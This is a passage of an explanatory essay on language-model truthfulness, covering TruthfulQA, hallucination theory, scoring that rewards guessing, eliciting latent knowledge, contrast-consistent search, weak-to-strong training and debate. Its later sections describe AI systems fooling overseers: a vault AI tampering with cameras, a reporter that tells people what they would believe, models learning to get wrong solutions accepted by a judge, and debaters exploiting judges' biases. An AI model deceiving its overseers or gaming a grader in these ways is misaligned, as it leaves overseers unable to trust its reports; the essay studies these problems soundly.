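Audits are also hard to do reliably. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set to see how many were actually wrong. Under his first set of rules, 69% were wrong. That figure fell to 60% and then to 48% as he found more cases in which the larger test set was wrong, or in which a program had only run out of time or followed a different convention.

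## Language models trained to predict text

Before a language model gets any reward from raters or checkers, its developers train it to predict text. This stage, called *pretraining*, needs no annotators, because the label for each stretch of text is the word that comes next. The label correctly records what somebody wrote. But a person who asks a chatbot whether cracking their knuckles will give them arthritis wants to know whether it will, and what people have written on the subject is only a proxy for the correct answer.

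### What a perfect predictor would repeat

The model takes the words so far and outputs a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For a text of $T$ words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \hat p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Language models are trained with log loss, so the best predictor gives each word a probability equal to the share of texts in which it comes next. Suppose 60 in 100 texts containing the words "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop" continue with "arthritis", repeating a common misconception. The best predictor gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.6. If a developer lowered that probability because the claim is false, further training on the same texts would push it back up. A chatbot that always outputs the most likely word would repeat the misconception every time.

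*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability under the training text. More text or a larger network can't remove these falsehoods, because both bring the model's probabilities closer to those of the training text.

Models also learn much that is true from the same training, because facts constrain much of what people write. Suppose 100 people multiply 1,241 by 123 and 30 of them get it wrong. Their wrong answers will scatter over many different numbers, so 152,643 remains by far the most likely continuation. No collection of text contains every product, so a model that could calculate would have a lower loss than one that could only remember. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had not learned to calculate this product and answered 14812. Facts similarly constrain timetables, match reports and computer programs, because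 their writers describe the same trains and goals or need their code to run. The knuckle myth survives in text because people copy it from one another, which makes it a systematic error.

A model's prediction also depends on the surrounding text. A good predictor would give "arthritis" a different probability after the opening of a medical textbook than after a forum post, so the same model can produce both the myth and its correction.

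### TruthfulQA and the larger models of 2021

To measure imitative falsehoods, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They tested the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful, and the team judged separately whether an answer was informative.

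The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the human. Changing the prompt affected how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but had little effect on how often they were both truthful and informative, so the encouraging prompt must have worked largely by producing more noncommittal answers.

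Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

As the mirror example suggests, small models often gave answers too empty to be false. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers, where vagueness doesn't help. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. The team had used GPT-3 to select questions, which weakens the result for GPT-3, but the GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not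 used for selection, showed the same trend.

The trend no longer held by January 2025, when *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) compared newer models. The most capable models often scored highest, and the best score was probably close to human performance. Evans and colleagues attribute part of the change to training after pretraining, some of which aims at truthfulness. Models with only pretraining score well below chatbots of similar general ability, but they also now seem to improve with size. One possible reason is that newer training text contains more corrections of these misconceptions, including discussions of the benchmark itself.

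Some high scores may also reflect faults in the benchmark. Its multiple-choice version gave one true answer and four or five false ones, and several of the false ones often paraphrased one another. Only one option is right, so a test-taker can rule out any two that mean the same thing without knowing the subject. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

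Evans and colleagues replaced this version with one that offers one true answer and one false one. Nearly all models scored higher on the new version, and the researchers took this as a sign that models had not relied much on the shortcuts. This is weak evidence, because random guessing gets half the answers right with two options and at most a fifth with five or six. The new version also has clues in its wording. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple statistical model that separates the true answers from the false ones without seeing the question, using six features such as the number of words and negations.

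The labels are less of a problem. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the original questions disagreed with 7% of the labels, and Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a reader objected that 60% of the sources for the true answers are Wikipedia pages. This hardly matters for questions about cracking knuckles or breaking mirrors, but if Wikipedia contained a misconception, the benchmark might mark it as true.

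### Invented details and facts seen once

Language models can repeat misconceptions from their training text, but they also invent false details that nobody has written, called *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

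Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be a terrible predictor of text, so training moves away from it. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of classifying them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. A classifier receives a statement that is equally likely to come from the training text's source or to be a random member of $E$, and it has to decide which. Any language model can do this job if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The two error rates are then related by

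$$\text{err}_{\text{generate}}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{classify}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability the text's source gives them.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of classification mistake. A false statement that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of its test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The classifier can also reject valid statements. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the text's source does. Valid statements can contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to this total, so false ones must account for the rest. Training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if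 the accepted statements had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would lower the log loss.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The formula gives an error rate of at least $2\times0.5-1/364$, or 99.7%. A date chosen at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

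Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Removing a statement at random then has a one in five chance of leaving the collection without that person's birthday. The next new statement should therefore also have about a one in five chance of giving a birthday that the collection lacks. A model that states birthdays as often as people do will state birthdays for these missing people too, and it will nearly always get them wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least 20%.

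The number of facts that appear once indicates how many other facts are missing. A model may have memorised the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The exact theorem also subtracts a correction that matters for small collections. If 20% of the statements are about facts that appear once and $\delta$ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million.

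Gaps in the text don't explain every hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives as a few tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

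The theorem also doesn't cover misconceptions. It grew out of a framework by Kalai and Vempala in which, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is any statement the source of the documents can produce. A model trained on documents that repeat the knuckle myth would not count as hallucinating when it repeated the myth. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by assuming the training text contains no errors. In practice both problems occur together, and Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to exceed their bound.

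### Grading that rewards guessing

These errors are avoidable after pretraining because developers can train a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small $p$ is.

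A penalty changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, the expected score for answering is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.75.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
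| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.) A grader can also create a 75% threshold without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for an abstention.

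Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. This can rank a worse model higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it abstained far more often. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

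Verifiers that reward only correct answers to mathematics and code problems have the same flaw.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks state their scoring rule in each question. To show the effect of the current scoring rules, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The error rates below are calculated from the scores the researchers published.

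| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the rule, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. These results support the claim about incentives, but they do not show that developers leave out such safeguards because of benchmarks, or that they would build different models if the benchmarks changed.

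### Tests of stated penalties

A scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. In the Nature experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

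Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold, though they abstain far more often when the prompt explicitly offers that option. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

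Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate anything. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. So poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, at least for models of this size.

Results for larger models are mixed. According to Moon's summary, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds, but often on the wrong questions. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only a 10% chance of being right to answer.

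Developers can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took each model's estimate that its answer was correct, adjusted it using labelled examples, and kept only answers whose adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. This beat the "I abstain" line at a 50% threshold when the labelled examples came from the test questions, but did worse than the line at a 75% threshold when the examples came from another set of questions. Moon also cites experiments in which models trained for one penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, whereas a single model trained to handle varying penalties responded only weakly. Putting the penalty into the reward may therefore work better than describing it in the question.

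A more practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues accept, is that chatbot users rarely state a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests commercial products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without stating the penalty beforehand. This measures how the products behave for ordinary users, but the grader chose the size of the penalty, and a user who only wants a rough idea might prefer a guess to no answer.

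Recent models still give many wrong answers when they could abstain. The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, for three models from earlier in 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of the questions correctly, so its 86% can't be a share of all questions. If it is the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of the whole test. That would be about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one, not the 1.5 that the website gets by dividing 86 by 57.

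### Whether a system trained on text can track the truth

A stronger criticism is that no system trained only on text can track the truth, however its developers grade it. An answer tracks a fact only if it depends on that fact, as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. If a mountain were 100 metres lower but every text about it stayed the same, a language model would still give the height it gives now. Its answer depends on the text, and on this view any accuracy it has comes from the people who wrote that text.

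But people also learn most of what they know from other people's words, which philosophers call learning by *testimony*. They are told their own date of birth, and most learn the heights of mountains from sources such as atlases. Someone who read a mountain's height in an atlas would also give the same figure if the mountain were lower and the atlas unchanged, yet most people would say that this reader knows the height. In practice, the atlas would have changed too. If the mountain had been lower, surveyors would have measured a smaller height and atlases would have printed it, so both the reader and the model would have learned that figure instead. An answer can depend on a fact through a chain of other people's observations, and its reliability then depends on how reliable the chain is.

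A language model can be accurate without understanding its answers, just as a thermometer can be accurate without a concept of heat. A critic might argue that "mountain" in a model's output does not refer to anything, because the model has only ever connected words with other words. Even if that is right, it concerns whether the model understands its answers.

The comparison with testimony is weaker in deciding whom to trust. David Hume thought people are justified in believing others only because experience has shown that what they say usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid objected that children have to believe a great deal before they can check any of it. On either view, an adult who catches a neighbour lying will start to doubt what the neighbour says. A text predictor that can recognise an unreliable writer gets a lower loss by reproducing that writer's mistakes. It may still need to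 distinguish truth from error, since it also has to predict text that corrects those mistakes, but pretraining does not favour the correction over the mistake. Researchers have looked for signs that models make this distinction in their internal states.

Text still seems to carry a good deal of truth. The largest models of 2021 did well on TruthfulQA's reworded trivia questions, although nobody had trained GPT-3 or GPT-Neo/J to be truthful. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining alone, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers were close to the share that were right, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model had been fitted only to what people write, so its probabilities could not have matched the answer key this closely if text were as likely to be wrong as right. The same training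 produces errors where the chain is missing, as with an unrecorded birthday, or passes on a mistake, as with knuckles.

But people also write the answer keys, often from the same books and websites that models learn from. A falsehood that appears in both the answer key and the training text will go unnoticed, like the labellers' mistakes on dusk photographs. Lin and colleagues could catch GPT-3 repeating the knuckle myth because someone had already investigated the question and published the answer.

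## Questions whose answers the trainers cannot check

Developers can't look up the answers to some of the questions they would most like to ask a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run. Raters can't reliably judge that much code, and tests cover only what someone thought of testing. But the model may contain relevant information, since it had to represent what the code does in order to write it. Researchers have tried several ways of training a model to report such information when nobody can check the report.

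### A vault whose cameras can be fooled

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. The system's predictor takes the camera's pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system chooses actions whose videos they would approve. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to rely on the predicted video.

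Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would still seem to show the diamond. But to predict that video, the predictor must have taken the picture into account, so its calculations contain information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. "Knowledge" here need only mean information that the predictions depend on.

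The obvious way to extract this information is to add a second output to the predictor, called the *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Designers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are certain what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. At least two reporters would fit the easy cases perfectly. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

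| What happens | Label from a person | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Diamond there | There | There |
| A clumsy theft on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A theft that people tend to miss | There | Gone | There |
| A theft that nobody could detect from the video | No reliable label | Gone | There |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss. Cases like the third favour the human simulator, in the same way that wrong labels on dusk photographs favoured a classifier that had learned the labellers' mistake.

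Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a remedy as soon as someone describes a plausible situation in which a bad reporter would score as well as the direct translator. They worry that a method suited to today's systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. They don't claim that training would necessarily produce the human simulator, and a remedy they reject might still work on real networks.

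### A better-informed labeller

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the case with what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three others, and finds no sign of them, will conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so the direct translator now has the lower loss.

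The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It also gets the operator's cases right, because a person could in principle recognise any trick a person devised. The two reporters give different answers only when the AI system uses a trick no human could have thought of, so no operator can supply training examples of it. One such trick would be corrupting the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that physicists don't understand.

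Other AI systems could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it did. In their example, training a program to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

Another remedy penalises complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's internal state into an answer is simpler than simulating a person. But translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a person is fixed. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas the following January and February. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family would reward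 a reporter whose answers help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could encode that information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

### Searching for consistent answers inside the network

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave a language model one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No". They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and subtracted the average for each kind of text so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate the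 comparison.

A small classifier, called a probe, turns the activations for the two texts into probabilities that each is true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the language model alone. It minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs where neither probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 1.45, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

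Across five models and ten datasets, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was meant for cases like this, but most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence comes from a single model.

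A probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to find the more accurate direction and reported that one, though they also described a way to choose that would, in principle, not need labels.

Burns and colleagues (2022) had expected that few features in a language model other than truth would be consistent, in the sense that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set the probability of "yes" to $p^+=h$ and the probability of "no" to $p^-=1-h$. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so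 the method's training loss is zero.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so the team ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word. In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes recovered her opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes made the same mistakes as Alice about companies but did well on other topics.

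These probes behaved much like the human simulator. Representing what various people believe helps a model predict text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect methods that add more consistency conditions to have similar trouble. They concede that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion. In either case, the probes did not find the answer to the question.

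*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by removing prominent but irrelevant features before the search. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. Models trained on such labels have performed as well as models trained on correct ones when the training set was small. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that this works because the pretrained model assigns some sets of labels a higher probability than others, which guards against overfitting. The model learned those probabilities from text, though, and people's shared misconceptions can also be consistent with one another.

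*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on data with difficulties that standard test sets lack. Most methods sorted one set of political claims by political leaning, even when prompted to judge accuracy. Other training sets had mostly correct examples, or mixed mathematics with political opinions on which a good method should give uncertain answers. No method did reliably well on any of these difficulties, and combining methods helped only partly. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

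### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, took a different approach with a team at OpenAI in 2023. Burns and colleagues kept the labels but let them be poor. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. The small model stands for a human supervisor and the large one for a system that surpasses people. The result is the share of the performance gap recovered:

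$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that large model.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
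| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting preferences between chatbot responses | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training without labels |

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence reward raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked well on all three tasks. Results were worst on the task closest to chatbot training, and the team concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably work poorly for systems that surpass people.

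With unlimited data, a student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every predictable mistake and recover none of the gap. The students did better because they trained briefly and had already learned much about the tasks from text. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as the student began to fit the mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on that task and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

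Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman system. First, a future model will probably represent human judgements very well, including mistaken ones, because text is full of human judgements. The large models in the experiment may have learned little about how small models go wrong, so they had less opportunity to imitate their supervisor. Second, the large models' training text contained examples of people doing similar tasks well. No text shows superhuman performance, so a future model's best abilities may be harder to bring out.

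*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the errors of a strong model trained on a weak model's labels. It finds that the main limits come from the weak model's accuracy and calibration, and from fitting its labels too closely. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies this approach to models that judge biological reasoning, and tries to select the most useful labels from a noisy set.

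### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a training method meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge has to follow the argument but doesn't have to find the errors alone.

The theoretical case for debate comes from computer science. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate with optimal play can settle any question in the class PSPACE before a judge limited to polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, while the judge can only do calculations of moderate length. ("Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

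A short check can settle a dispute over a long calculation. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The debater defending the false total must state a total for each half of the list. If the two add up to the false total, at least one of them is also false, and the opponent says which. After ten such halvings, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up.

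This works because each false claim contains a smaller false claim that the opponent can find, and because the judge makes no mistake at the end. A real argument may lack both features. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes theoretical work on arguments too obscure for an honest debater to refute easily, and a proof that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

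In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without such an advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In later experiments, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

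The gain is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started below 50%, so random changes of answer would have raised its accuracy towards that level. It started low partly because the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges often sided with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias.

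These experiments used debate to inform a judge, but debate was originally meant to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, the model also wrote a critique of its solution, and received more reward for the critique when the judge rejected the solution. Without critiques, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With them, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

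Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The result also depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. In similar experiments by another group, accuracy rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

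Christiano and colleagues argue that even a perfect version of debate would not solve the vault problem. A debater can win only with reasons the judge can follow. If the predictor's information about the diamond depends on patterns nobody could explain to the judge in the time available, the honest debater has no winning argument.

### Answerable questions as stand-ins

All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew, because otherwise they could not have scored the results. *MechELK* (2026), another method for finding latent knowledge, also measures success by how well its results match known answers, partly using models that researchers had trained to answer wrongly. Researchers hope that a method that works on these questions will also work on ones that nobody can answer.

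A method's failures on questions people can answer are better evidence of how it will do on harder questions than its successes are. If a method sorts film reviews by a stray word, there is no reason to expect it to ignore stray features when the questions get harder. Success is more ambiguous, because a perfect human simulator answers correctly every question that people can answer. No number of such questions can distinguish it from the direct translator. Similarly, errors that a verifier accepts don't show up as errors in any record of training.

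Weak-to-strong and debate experiments partly avoid this problem by using a supervisor that is weaker than the researchers. Burns and colleagues had better labels than the small model's, so they would have seen if the large model had only imitated the small one. Their results are therefore good evidence that a model can surpass its own supervisor. Concluding that a model could also surpass every human supervisor requires assuming that people's mistakes and superhuman tasks resemble the mistakes and tasks in the experiment in the ways that matter. The two differences the team named are reasons to doubt this assumption.

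Researchers can test some of these doubts by making the stand-ins more realistic. Canavan and colleagues did this by adding suspected difficulties to the data, and performance fell. High scores on standard test sets therefore depended partly on the absence of these difficulties, though the result doesn't show how often they occur in real tasks.

Known answers can also influence a method that officially doesn't use them. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", as the CCS team had. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half the language tasks until the end. Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key out of their debate training. Accuracy that stays near its peak is especially useful to a developer who cannot measure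 when to stop training. But a developer with no answer key would have had more difficulty with the unlimited critiques, because they would have seen the critic win almost every time without being able to tell how often it deserved to win.

### Later outcomes and checkable parts

An optimist can reply that most important questions can eventually be checked. Somebody can open the vault and look for the diamond, just as forecasters can wait for tomorrow's weather. Designers could train the reporter on the results of these inspections, which don't depend on what a person can see in the video. A human simulator would then lose points whenever an inspection revealed a theft that the video had hidden.

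Using many independent sensors would be a real improvement, and Christiano and colleagues recommend it. But they don't want to rely on sensors, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. If inspections miss even one in 100 kinds of tampering, the system can learn to favour that kind, just as models learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors.

Outcomes can also arrive too late, as Byrnes argued about learned estimates of value. If an inspection finds the vault empty, that result improves the next reporter, but the diamond is already gone. Outcomes exist only for actions that someone took, so they don't show what a rejected plan would have done. Hospital records, for example, don't show how patients in intensive care would have fared on a ward. Some outcomes are also uninformative, since a program that has run for a year without trouble may be safe or may contain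 a weakness that no one has used yet.

Checking the easier parts of an answer avoids the wait, and proof checkers already do this well in mathematics. Debate extends this to arguments, and it should help wherever a wrong answer contains a mistake small enough for the judge to recognise. A version that takes less work is to train a model on easy questions and hope that it generalises to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training a probe to tell whether statements about which of two numbers is larger were true. Such easy-to-hard methods, like the methods without labels, did significantly worse on the more difficult datasets.

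An answer can be wrong even when each part of it is correct. In a million lines of code, one function might read a customer's address and another might send a message to an outside server. A reviewer could have good reason to approve each function and still miss that together they send customers' addresses to a stranger.
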